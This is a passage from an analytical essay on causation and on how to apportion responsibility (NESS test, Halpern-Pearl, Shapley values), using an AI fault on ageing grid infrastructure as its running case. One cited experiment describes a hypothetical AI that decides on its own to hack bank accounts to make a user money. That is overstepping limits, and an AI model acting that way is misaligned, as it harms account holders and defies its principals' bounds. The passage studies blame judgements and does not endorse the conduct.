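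The test also handles preemption. Suppose the first fire burns the house down before the second arrives. A set of conditions that includes the second fire is sufficient to destroy the house only if it also includes the house still standing when that fire arrives. The house has already burned down by then, so only the first fire is a cause.

The NESS test can also identify causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. Suppose three factories each release one unit of a chemical into a river, and two units are enough to kill the fish. The fish would still have died if any one factory had released nothing, and one factory's unit alone would not have killed them. But each factory's unit is a necessary part of a pair that is sufficient to kill the fish, so all three factories were causes.

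Wright and Puppe, who developed the test, disagree about unequal contributions. Suppose two units are enough to kill the fish, and one factory releases two while another releases one. The smaller release does not seem necessary to any sufficient set, because the larger one is enough. Wright still counts it as a cause. He describes the larger release as "at least one unit", which is true, and adds the smaller release to make two. In his view, it makes no physical difference who supplied which unit. Puppe refuses to describe an actual release this way, so for her only the larger factory caused the deaths.

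Halpern thinks the answer depends on what the polluters could have done. In his version, one defendant discharges 15 units and the other 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. If the first defendant has only an on/off switch, the second defendant's discharge is not a cause. If the first can release any amount, we can consider a case in which it releases 4 units, where the injury occurs only if the second releases its 13. This setup is reasonable, but it has the strange result that whether the second defendant's discharge is a cause depends on how finely the first defendant can control its own.

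A more serious difficulty is the meaning of "sufficient". In an example Halpern takes from Wright, Pamela drinks tea that Claire has poisoned, but David shoots her dead before the poison acts. Drinking the poisoned tea looks sufficient for Pamela's death, and drinking it without the poison would not be, so Claire seems to have caused the death. Wright replies that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, which she wasn't. Halpern answers that this extra condition does not make the set any more sufficient, because someone who drinks the poison ends up dead whether or not somebody shoots her first. He also asks whether, if we need that condition, we must add that Pamela was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

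Wright answers that sufficiency here means more than a guarantee that the harm will occur. A causal law describes how one kind of event produces another, and all of that law's conditions must actually hold. Poison kills by a process that requires a living victim, and that process was never completed. I think this gets Pamela's case right, but Halpern has a point that someone still has to specify the causal laws. Investigators who don't know whether a new drug can kill, or whether a software fault can overload a line, can't find out from the NESS test.

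Honoré and Gardner ask whether the test also lets in too many causes. Suppose a man sells a gun to a killer who already had access to another one. The sale passes the NESS test because that gun was part of what killed the victim, although the victim would have died without it. One response is that the seller did contribute, because the killer used his gun. Wright also accepts chains of causes, which creates another problem. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, considers what happens if Suzy does *not* throw her rock. Billy's rock then hits the bottle because Suzy's did not get there first. Under the NESS test, this chain makes Suzy's not throwing a cause of the broken bottle, even though the bottle would also have broken if she had thrown.

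Beckers calls that result unacceptable and adds a counterfactual condition. Something is a cause only if, under at least one alternative to it, the same harm would not have happened or would have needed a link outside the actual chain. If Suzy doesn't throw, the chain runs through her rock, which doesn't hit, and then Billy's. Throwing would have led to the harm through her rock alone, which is already in that chain, so not throwing isn't a cause. If she does throw, the chain contains only her rock. Not throwing would have added Billy's rock as a new link, so her throw is a cause, as it should be.

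### Halpern and Pearl's account

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl still use a counterfactual test, but they apply it under different circumstances. Their account starts with a model made of variables and equations. For the two fires, let *F*₁ equal 1 if the first fire is burning and 0 if it is not, and define *F*₂ the same way for the second. Let *H* equal 1 if the house burns and 0 if it does not. If either fire is enough to burn the house, *H* = max(*F*₁, *F*₂). If the wood is so wet that it takes both fires, *H* = min(*F*₁, *F*₂).

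In the first model, changing *F*₁ to 0 leaves *H* at 1, so the but-for test fails. Halpern and Pearl allow us to set *F*₂ to 0 first. The house then burns if *F*₁ is 1 but not if *F*₁ is 0, so the first fire is a cause, and so is the second, by the same argument.

Without some restriction, this would also make Billy's throw a cause, since it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. The account therefore requires the harm to follow even if we restore the actual values of other facts on the path between the supposed cause and the harm. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole, so Billy's throw fails the test.

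This works only if the model has a variable for whether each rock hits. In a model with just the two throws and the broken bottle, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and both count as causes. Halpern compares the missing variable to the evidence a court would want, such as which side a bullet entered from. For a blackout, that evidence might be a log of which device tripped first. Some generator owners in the Iberian blackout had kept no such records, and without them investigators may be unable to tell a cause that came first from one that came too late.

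The two accounts agree about most simple cases, but Beckers gives equations on which they differ. The equations could describe a power grid in which a switch connects a transformer to one of two lines, both carrying a dangerous surge. The switch is set to line 2, and the surge on that line destroys the transformer. By the NESS test, the surge on line 1 is not a cause, because it never reached the transformer and was not necessary to any sufficient set of actual conditions. Most definitions in Halpern and Pearl's style count it as a cause, because they allow us to imagine the switch set to line 1, where that surge would have made the difference. This is hard to believe, since line 1 was disconnected from the transformer.

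Halpern accepts that two reasonable models of an event can give different answers, and sees that as an advantage, since people in court already argue about which description of the events is right. For a blackout, his account would shift the argument from whether the AI was a cause to which variables belong in the model, a question on which engineers can at least offer evidence. Like the NESS test, his account still gives only a "yes" or "no", though Halpern and Hana Chockler later extended it with a numerical degree of responsibility.

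### Why oxygen is a cause but not the culprit

Oxygen counts as a cause of the fire under every test so far. The house would not have burned without it, and it was a necessary element of the set of conditions sufficient for the fire. By the same reasoning, the causes of the blackout include the customers using electricity that day and the decision to build a grid.

In 1965 Mackie described such factors in general terms as INUS conditions, each "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". Ageing equipment is not sufficient by itself for a loss of 100, but it is a necessary part of a combination that is sufficient, along with the AI fault and ordinary demand for power. The combination is unnecessary because an ice storm could have done the same damage. The AI fault and the ordinary demand are also INUS conditions. As Wright and Puppe point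 out, Mackie used the description mainly to analyse general regularities and kept a but-for test for single events. His description explains why the list of causes is so long but gives no reason to shorten it.

Hart and Honoré thought that people shorten the list of but-for causes by looking for something abnormal. As Honoré and Gardner describe the idea, oxygen explains a fire only if the room was supposed to be free of it, perhaps because a laboratory kept reactive materials there. What counts as abnormal also depends on who is asking. A physicist explaining the collapse of the World Trade Center might discuss the strength of steel and never mention the hijackers, while a political scientist would do the reverse.

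Whether an earlier act counts as a cause can depend on whether a later one was deliberate. In a case that Halpern adapts from Hart and Honoré, Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's spill as a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but not if he acted maliciously, even though the physical process is the same. If an attacker deliberately triggered the AI fault, people might therefore treat both the fault and the old equipment as background conditions, at least when explaining the blackout in ordinary conversation.

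Wright rejects this last step. He thinks every factor that passes the NESS test is a cause, and that singling out some of them is a decision about responsibility. Others reply that lawyers and historians can draw genuine causal distinctions that physicists do not need. Both sides agree that the oxygen made a difference, but they disagree about whether to call it a cause. For apportioning blame, it seems safer to follow Wright and separate identifying causes from deciding responsibility. If an inquiry leaves the ageing equipment off its list of causes because old equipment is ordinary, it omits a factor that made a difference of 90.

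### When does neglect become a cause?

Halpern names three sources for our sense of what is normal: how often something happens, whether it is morally right, and whether it follows an agreed convention. These can conflict for long-neglected infrastructure, because neglect makes old equipment more common while taking it further from the required standard. If most of a country's networks are old, then ageing is normal, as oxygen is, and the AI fault stands out. But if the rules required the utility to replace its transformers after 40 years and these were 55 years old, they were abnormal by that rule, however common such old transformers had become.

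Halpern's seat belt example shows how a standard can decide whether something counts as a cause. If a belt that breaks in a crash was weaker than the law requires, we can call it a cause of the passenger's death. If it met the requirement and broke under extreme force, we blame the crash. Similarly, a transformer within its permitted life would tend to count as part of the background to an AI failure, and one past its permitted life as a cause of the damage.

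Neglect is also a failure to act, and some philosophers, including Michael Moore, deny that failures to act can cause anything. Wright, Puppe and Halpern disagree, but if failures to act can be causes, the but-for test counts too many people as causes. If a doctor forgets to treat a patient, the 99 other doctors in the hospital have also failed to treat him, and he would have recovered if any of them had treated him. Halpern singles out the doctor assigned to the patient, because assigned doctors normally treat their patients and the others normally don't. Similarly, everyone in the country failed to replace the old transformers, but the utility stands out if replacing them was its job. The regulator may stand out too if it refused to let the utility raise the money.

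A weakness that nobody had a duty to repair, like the rock under Québec, still passes the but-for test, but people are less likely to name it when asked what went wrong. Psychologists have tested how strong this tendency is.

### Experiments on choosing a cause

In a 2008 experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen, leaving none when someone needs one. Assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors are not. Both acts were necessary for the problem, but participants overwhelmingly agreed that the professor had caused it and did not say the same of the assistant.

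Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, explain such results by supposing that people imagine alternative situations at random and imagine normal ones more often. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) developed this into a measure in *Normality and actual causal strength*. Suppose an outcome needs two causes. Let *p* be the chance that someone imagines the first cause as present, and *q* the chance for the second, with higher values for more normal events. If the person imagines the first cause as absent, the outcome disappears, and the cause passes a test of necessity. If they imagine it as present, they check whether the outcome follows, which it does with probability *q*. The strength of the first cause is then

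(1 − *p*) + *pq* = 1 − *p*(1 − *q*).

For the loss that needed both the AI fault and the ageing, suppose *p* is 0.1 for the fault, because it is unusual, and *q* is 0.8 for the ageing, because it is ordinary. The fault then has a strength of 0.98 and the ageing 0.28. If people learn that the utility broke a maintenance rule, and *q* drops to 0.1 too, both causes have a strength of 0.91. People now see the ageing as much more of a cause and the fault as slightly less of one, although the equipment and the software have not changed.

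When either cause is enough alone, removing one would not prevent the outcome, so only the test of sufficiency matters and the formula for strength becomes *p*. An unusual cause should then seem *weaker* than an ordinary one, as in the experiment with the die and the coin. If either defect alone would have blacked out the hospital, the fault would have a strength of 0.1 and the ageing 0.8. Icard and colleagues called this effect "abnormal deflation" and confirmed it in two studies. The effect is good evidence for the model, because a simple tendency to blame whatever is unusual would predict the opposite.

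The formula also predicts that making one factor abnormal raises its strength more when the other factor is abnormal too. With the ageing at 0.8, making the fault abnormal (reducing *p* from 0.8 to 0.1) raises its strength by only 0.14. With the ageing at 0.1, the same change raises it by 0.63. In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) tested for this kind of interaction with 1,000 participants who judged breaches of moral rules and 3,000 who judged malfunctions, and found robust evidence for it.

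Participants might say "cause" when they mean "blame", which would make these results less interesting. Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, therefore showed people animations of physical objects interacting, with nobody to blame, and found the same patterns. So blame cannot be the whole explanation, though it could still add to the effect when the story involves people or companies.

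### Blaming people and machines

Experiments that put a human and a machine in the same accident have produced less consistent results. Awad and colleagues, in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), described crashes involving cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. In one study, the machine in a fully autonomous car received an average blame score of 75.6. The machine's score was 59.5 when it drove with a human as backup, and 48.5 when it was the backup for a human driver. When the only mistake was a bad intervention by the backup, humans scored 53.4 and machines 49.8, which was not a statistically significant difference. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

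Another study, by Franklin and colleagues, found more blame for automated drivers in every situation it tested. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, attribute the conflict to differences in what the two studies compared. Neither study is enough to conclude that people are generally lenient or harsh toward machines.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In the first of five experiments, 50 participants read about a user who asks an AI to make money, and the AI chooses to hack into bank accounts. They rated the AI at 80 out of 100 as a cause and the user at 42. A second experiment, with about 160 participants, added a version in which the user orders the hacking. In that version, the user scored 82 and the AI 62. Participants chose a main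 cause even though their but-for judgments, of how likely the theft would have been without the user or without the AI, did not differ significantly.

When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered the hacking and a human carried it out, the human scored about 84 and the AI 56. The human therefore scored higher than the AI both when giving the order and when following it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI as less free to refuse. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests significantly reduced the user's scores but barely affected the AI's.

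The last experiment raises the most worrying problem for turning such ratings into shares of blame. Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model, which planned the theft, and a separate tool, which carried it out. In the version where the user had only asked for money, the user's causal score fell from 51 to 25, even though the user had done nothing different and the scores did not have to add up to a fixed total. A company might therefore reduce a customer's apparent responsibility, or its own, just by describing its product as having more parts.

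Like these ratings, interviews in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) suggest that blaming an AI does not stop people from blaming humans. In every situation they discussed, participants found some fault with the person using the AI, often for continuing to use it or for giving it poor instructions. Others blamed the programmer or developer.

Real jurors cannot assign fault to an AI, because it is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know where that blame goes instead. They asked 199 American participants to act as jurors in stories about harm involving generative AI, such as the deletion of a business's data, and to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both of their stories, 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then said that the AI could not be at fault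 and asked for a new division. Three participants who had started with identical percentages for the same story ended up far apart:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First participant, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second participant, without the AI | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

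The first participant passed all the AI's fault to its deployer, as a court would if it treated the AI like an employee. The second increased everyone else's share in proportion. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the deployer's. Across the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, 73% moved some of its share to the victim or the user. Scaling up in proportion explains many of those cases, but in 27% the victim or user received more than a proportional increase would give them. The participants were recruited online, read short written stories and did not deliberate with one another. A real jury might correct some of these shifts, but nobody would see them in a trial because jurors never record how much they would have blamed the AI.

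## Can a formula divide responsibility fairly?

Anyone who divides responsibility with a formula has to explain how they turned a story into percentages, which jurors never have to do. The survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) describes two main approaches. One measures how close each cause came to being decisive. The other adds the causes one at a time and averages the difference each one makes over all possible orders.

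### How close a cause was to being decisive

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, extends Halpern and Pearl's yes-or-no account of causation by giving each cause a degree of responsibility. That degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the cause to become decisive. A factor that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single voter made a difference, but if five voters had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter would have been decisive. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1.

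These degrees add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the unanimous one, so they are not shares of a whole. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and they recommend the measure to engineers. If a component has a degree of 1, its failure alone brings the system down, while a degree of 1/3 means that the system can survive two failures.

The measure applies to outcomes that either happen or don't, so using it for the network means choosing a threshold for the loss. The choice changes the results a great deal, even though the fault and the ageing together cause a loss of 100 every time:

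| Outcome to explain | AI fault | Ageing |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of at least 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A loss of at least 15 | 0 | 1 |
| A loss of at least 50 | 1 | 1 |

Either defect alone would have caused a loss of at least 10, so each makes a difference to that outcome only when the other is absent. The loss reaches 15 if and only if the network is ageing, so the fault has no effect on that outcome. A loss of 50 requires both defects.

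The formula also ignores the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on it and another leaves 100. They report a degree of 1/2 for each person, but their definition gives each a degree of 1, since the porch would have survived without either load. They propose weighting the causes. A cause's degree would then be its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of whatever else has to change. This would give 0.9 and 0.1 if either load could have broken the porch alone. But when the collapse needs both loads, nothing else has to change, so both people still have a degree of 1. The weights don't help with their own example, or with the two companies that dumped nine units and one unit of chemical into a river.

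### What the agent knew

Chockler and Halpern define a second number, the degree of blame, to account for what an agent knows. It is the expected value of the degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent thought possible before acting. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks there is a one in ten chance that he has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

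Suppose an AI developer knows that its software has a fault but thinks there is a 5% chance that the network is ageing. If the network is ageing, the fault's degree of responsibility for a loss of at least 50 is 1. If the network is sound, it is 0, because no such loss occurs. The developer's degree of blame is therefore 0.05. But if the developer should have read maintenance records that showed the network's age, its degree of blame relative to that knowledge is 1. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented side effects. Their formula does not determine which state of knowledge to use, so lawyers would still have to argue about what the developer ought to have known.

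In another example, Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Glenn catches one, which costs him $300. Of every 30 people in his position who fall ill, 20 would have done so anyway and 10 fall ill because of the spraying. Joe's degree of blame is therefore 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. But the fraction expresses our uncertainty about whether Glenn would have caught the cold without the spraying, not the share of the cold that Joe caused.

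### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a fair way to divide a surplus among the people who had produced it together. Applied to a loss, it works by adding the causes one at a time, recording how much each adds, and averaging over every possible order. Let *v*(*S*) be the loss if only the causes in a group *S* were present. With *n* causes, the share of cause *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

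The sum covers every group *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of causes in the group. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the causes in *S* come before *i*.

Two causes can be counted in only two orders. The AI fault adds 10 if we count it first and 80 if we count it second, so its share is the average, (10 + 80)/2 = 45. The ageing adds 20 if counted first and 90 if counted second, so its share is 55. Each cause gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction of 70.

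The usual argument for this average is that no other rule meets four conditions, or axioms. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) adapts Shapley's original proof of that uniqueness. For causes of a loss, the conditions are:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole loss.
- **Null player:** a cause that never changes the loss gets nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two causes that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares.
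- **Additivity:** if the loss is the sum of two smaller losses, a cause's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each.

We can see how the conditions produce 45 and 55 by dividing the loss of 100 into three parts. The fault causes a loss of 10 whether or not the network is ageing, so the ageing is a null player for that part and the fault gets all 10. By the same reasoning, the ageing gets the 20 that it causes with or without the fault. The last 70 occurs only when both are present, so the two are symmetric and get 35 each. Additivity lets us add these shares, which gives the fault 10 + 35 = 45 and the ageing 20 + 35 = 55.

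The judgement about fairness lies in the symmetry axiom. A rule that always gave AI faults 90% of any interaction would assign 73 to the fault and 27 to the ageing, and would still meet the other three conditions. No measurement of the blackout could show that 35 is a more accurate share of the 70 than 63. The two causes are alike only in how they affect the size of the loss, though symmetry may look like a matter of logic because neither produces any of the 70 alone. One could be the result of recklessness and the other of bad luck, and symmetry requires us to ignore that difference.

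Additivity matters too, because it lets us consider the 70 separately. We could instead divide the whole loss in proportion to the separate effects, 10 and 20, which would give the fault 33 and the ageing 67. This rule is efficient, treats symmetric causes equally and gives nothing to a null player, but it isn't additive. It also works badly when most of the damage comes from the combination. If the fault alone had caused no loss and the ageing alone a loss of 1, the rule would assign the entire 100 to the ageing, although correcting the AI would have prevented 99 of it. If neither had caused any loss alone, the rule couldn't divide the loss at all.

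The Shapley value can differ between cases that have the same degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern compare the only voter in a 1–0 election with a winning voter in a 100–99 election. Both have a degree of 1, even though 99 others voted the same way as the second voter. If we give a group of voters a value of 1 whenever it could have reversed the result, the Shapley value is 1 for the only voter and 1/100 for each winner in the larger election. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), Friedenberg and Halpern later used the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. The paper notes that Ferey and Dehez had already applied it to lawsuits in which the damage each party does depends on what earlier parties did.

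The result still depends on how we assign values to groups. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) base a group's value on whether it could have prevented the outcome while everyone else acted as they did. Neither Suzy nor Billy could have saved the bottle alone, but together they could have, so each gets 1/2. Halpern and Pearl's account gives Billy nothing, because his rock never hit the bottle. Baier and colleagues defend their result by imagining that Suzy and Billy are assassins who shoot at the same person without knowing about each other, in which case we would hold both responsible. This defense is persuasive for two people with the same intention, but less so for the AI that cuts off a district an hour before a worn transformer would have failed, because the same calculation assigns half the responsibility for the outage to a transformer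 that was still working.

### Smoking and asbestos

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, tested a formula of this kind on real data. They used lung-cancer risks that Hilt and colleagues published in 1986 from the Norwegian county of Telemark:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.51% |

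Suppose a smoker who worked with asbestos develops lung cancer. With both exposures, the risk was 4.51%. Without smoking it would have been 0.67%, a reduction of 85%, and without asbestos it would have been 0.95%, a reduction of 79%. These two but-for fractions add up to 164%. Smoking alone adds 0.83 percentage points to the baseline risk of 0.12%, asbestos alone adds 0.55, and their interaction adds the remaining 3.01, two-thirds of the total risk.

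Luo and colleagues begin with the individual worker. They assume that neither exposure ever prevents cancer, which leaves five kinds of worker who could have fallen ill after both exposures. They then decide how to divide responsibility for each kind:

| When this worker gets cancer | Possible proportion of cases | Smoking | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with both exposures | 66.74–78.94% | 50% | 50% |
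| With either exposure | 0–12.20% | 50% | 50% |
| With smoking, whatever the asbestos | 6.21–18.40% | 100% | 0% |
| With asbestos, whatever the smoking | 0–12.20% | 0% | 100% |
| Always | 2.66% | 0% | 0% |

From the four risks, we can calculate only ranges for the number of workers of each kind, just as different mixtures of people produced identical statistics in Pearce and Greenland's two-person group. But this uncertainty doesn't change how the rule divides responsibility. Suppose we replace one worker for whom only smoking matters and one for whom only asbestos matters with one who needs both exposures and one who needs either. The four risks stay the same, and the rule still assigns a total of 100% to smoking and 100% to asbestos across the two workers.

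The average over all the kinds of worker therefore depends only on the four risks. Smoking's share is

(4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) = 51.77%.

The corresponding calculation for asbestos gives 45.57%. The remaining 2.66% is the baseline, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the worker's own vulnerability and other unmeasured factors.

These percentages match the Shapley values exactly. Smoking's separate effect of 0.83 plus half of the 3.01 is 2.335, which is 51.77% of 4.51. For asbestos, 0.55 plus half of 3.01 is 2.055, or 45.57%. They match because each row of the table already contains the Shapley split for that kind of worker, and additivity lets us average the rows. So the percentages rest on the same judgement that the two exposures should share an interaction equally. Dividing the excess risk in proportion to the separate effects would instead give about 60% to smoking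 and 40% to asbestos, compared with about 53% and 47% under the equal split when the baseline is excluded.

Under this rule, smoking bears all, half or none of the responsibility for any individual case. Nobody can tell which applies, so the figure of 51.77% averages over the possibilities. Joe's third of a cold came entirely from uncertainty, but this figure also depends on a convention about sharing responsibility. For a smoker who was never exposed to asbestos, the convention doesn't apply and the formula becomes the same calculation as Joe's, which gives (0.95 − 0.12)/0.95, or 87%.

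A companion paper, *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026), assigns the 50% shares to a tobacco company and an asbestos company instead of to the exposures. That step needs further argument, because the worker may have chosen to smoke knowing the risks while the employer concealed the asbestos. A court may also refuse to split the harm, as the UK Supreme Court did in the asbestos case *Sienkiewicz v Greif*.

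### Changing the rule and the assumptions

Luo and colleagues tried three other rules on the same data. What they call the balanced rule reserves a large share for the worker's background vulnerability, including 40% when the worker would have stayed healthy without both exposures. The workplace-oriented rule treats negligent exposure to asbestos as worse than smoking, and the smoking-oriented rule does the reverse. The last two rules don't make the uncertainty cancel out, so they give ranges:

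| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| Balanced | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
| Smoking-oriented | 61.15–62.37% | 35.23–36.45% | 2.39% |
| Workplace-oriented | 40.20–41.42% | 56.19–57.41% | 2.39% |

Smoking's share varies from about a third to more than 60% depending on the rule, and the workplace-oriented rule puts asbestos first. The ranges are only about 1.2 percentage points wide, so the choice of rule matters far more than the uncertainty about which kind of worker fell ill. Not all the rules measure causal contribution. The workplace-oriented rule assigns 20% to asbestos even for a worker who would have developed cancer from smoking alone, though that may be a reasonable penalty for creating a hazard.

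In a second test, Luo and colleagues raised the risk from asbestos alone from 0.67% to an invented 4.00% and left the other three risks unchanged. The equal-split rule gave asbestos 82.48% and smoking 14.86%, and asbestos came first under all four rules. The rankings match because the separate effects now account for almost all the risk and the interaction is slightly negative. A formula is therefore most reliable when there is little interaction to divide, but the parties also need it least in those cases.

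The equal-split result also assumes that there is no confounding and that neither exposure protects anyone. No confounding means that the groups would have had the same risks if they had had the same exposures. If asbestos workers who smoked also breathed more dust than those who didn't, the 4.51% would include the effect of the extra dust. Luo and colleagues support the second assumption by noting that the four risks rise with each exposure, but averages can rise even if a few individuals benefit. If some did, the formula would no longer follow from the four risks. The method covers only two causes and a yes-or-no outcome, and extending it to more causes is difficult because the number of possible kinds of person grows rapidly.

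### How investigators list the causes

Another weakness of the Shapley value is that a cause's share depends on how finely investigators divide the other causes, which matters for disasters with complicated histories. The AI fault receives half of the 70 that needs both the fault and the ageing. If investigators instead describe the ageing as two failures, worn transformers and outdated safety relays, and find that the damage required both, symmetry gives each of the three necessary causes a third. The AI's share of the 70 falls from 35 to about 23, although the blackout is the same. If they divided the ageing into nine weaknesses, all of them necessary, the AI's share would be a tenth.

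The AI company would therefore want a detailed list of the network's problems, and the utility would want a detailed list of the AI's. The utility might divide the AI fault into a software bug and a missing emergency shutdown. If the two parts of each divided cause do damage only together, the shares of the full loss of 100 are:

| Causes listed | AI's total | Network's total |
|---|---|---|
| AI fault; ageing | 45 | 55 |
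| AI fault; worn transformers; outdated relays | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Software bug; missing shutdown; ageing | 56.7 | 43.3 |

In the last row, the AI's share overtakes the network's. The degree of responsibility avoids this problem when a harm needs every cause, because each cause has a degree of 1 however long the list is. But it doesn't divide the loss. A court could divide the loss between the parties first and then divide each party's share among its failures, but the result would depend on who owned what. If the utility had sold its transformers to another company, the court would be dividing the loss among three parties.

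Causes that vary in severity create another choice. Let *x* be the severity of the AI fault and *y* the severity of the ageing, each running from 0 to 1. The formula 10*x* + 20*y* + 70*xy* reproduces all four losses in the network table. Baier and colleagues describe an extension called the Aumann–Shapley value, which raises all the severities together in proportion and adds up what each contributes along the way. It again gives 45 and 55. But 10*x* + 20*y* + 70*x*²*y* also reproduces the four losses, and it raises the AI's share to 56.7 because the interaction grows faster as the AI fault becomes more severe. To calculate these shares, investigators would therefore need to know what milder faults would have done, as well as the four losses. They would also have to justify raising the severities in proportion rather than in some other way.

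### Two cars on a snowy road

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, May 2026) extends the Shapley approach to agents whose actions have uncertain results. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction on a snowy road. The chance of failing to stop after braking is 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

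To calculate each car's responsibility, Mu and Najib find the chance of a crash if only some of the cars act as they did and the others do their best to prevent one:

| Cars that don't brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car's decision adds 0.48 to the risk of a crash if we count it first and 0.8 if we count it second, which averages 0.64. The second car's decision adds 0.08 or 0.4, which averages 0.24. Together they are responsible for 0.88, and nobody is responsible for the other 0.12, because the cars could have crashed even if both had braked. The snow is a fragility in this sense, and the method separates the risk it made unavoidable from the risk the cars added.

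The first car bears more responsibility because it was more likely to stop if it tried, which seems fair if we judge only the decisions at the junction. Suppose, though, that the second car slides more because its manufacturer fitted cheap tyres. With tyres as good as the first car's, the second car would bear 0.48, twice as much as with the cheap ones. The manufacturer could therefore reduce its car's responsibility by making the car less safe. To avoid that result, the model would have to include the choice of tyres as an earlier decision, just as a model of a blackout might have to include a developer's decision not to install an emergency shutdown.

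Mu and Najib prove that their measure is efficient, treats symmetric agents equally and gives nothing to agents who make no difference. They also argue that an agent's responsibility for "A or B" can never exceed the sum of its responsibilities for A and for B, but this is not true in general. Suppose an AI can choose between two settings. Under the first, a coin toss decides whether a blackout and a flood both happen or neither does. Under the second, the toss decides which one of them happens. The AI chooses the second. The chance of a blackout is 0.5 under either setting, and so is the chance of a flood, so the AI bears no responsibility for either event on its own. But its choice raised the chance of at least one disaster from 0.5 to 1, so its responsibility for "a blackout or a flood" is 0.5. An inquiry that examined each disaster separately would find that the AI bore no responsibility.

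*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) raises a different objection. Shapley-based measures assign more blame to whoever contributes more, regardless of what each party should have known. The paper considers an AI that is supposed to refer uncertain cases to a human. If the AI fails to refer a case that the human would also have got wrong, the paper still holds the AI and the designer of the referral system responsible, because a responsible system would have asked for help. This is a reasonable standard for judging conduct, but a measure of causal contribution should not include the failure to refer the case, because it made no difference to the outcome.

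### AI agents and faulty infrastructure

Software developers face this problem on a small scale when an AI agent makes a mistake over several steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that returns to a step, lets the agent decide again, and measures how often the run still ends badly. If a failure needs two bad steps, testing each step while keeping the other bad makes both look fully responsible, with effects that add up to about 2. If the agent also retakes the other step, both effects look close to zero. In a simulation with two such steps, the Shapley calculation gave them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of about 0.91. This confirms that the tool calculates the equal split correctly, but it isn't evidence that an equal split is right.

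Shah's tool tests the agent's own steps, while Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, examined failures that begin elsewhere. In one scenario, a payment agent closes a customer's case because a message confirming the payment never arrived. Sharma simulated 545 episodes with known causes, 365 of them caused by message faults. A method that could change only the agent's decisions attributed all 365 to the agent, along with $114,383.40 in losses. Correcting the decisions it identified recovered none of the money. The method was bound to fail because it could not represent a lost message, but an inquiry that lists only an AI's decisions as possible causes would make the same mistake. Sharma's agents were fixed programs, not language models, and the amounts depend on how the simulator generates faults.

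Sharma also found that message faults interacted, so scoring them one at a time could not account for the loss in 27.8% of episodes. When either of two faults was enough to cause the loss, repairing only one changed nothing, and the Shapley value divided the responsibility between them. Some values were negative because a fault can accidentally prevent a worse loss, so Sharma avoids calling them shares. Sharma keeps the symmetry condition because Kelen and colleagues warned that dropping it to reflect the order of causes can give counterintuitive results.

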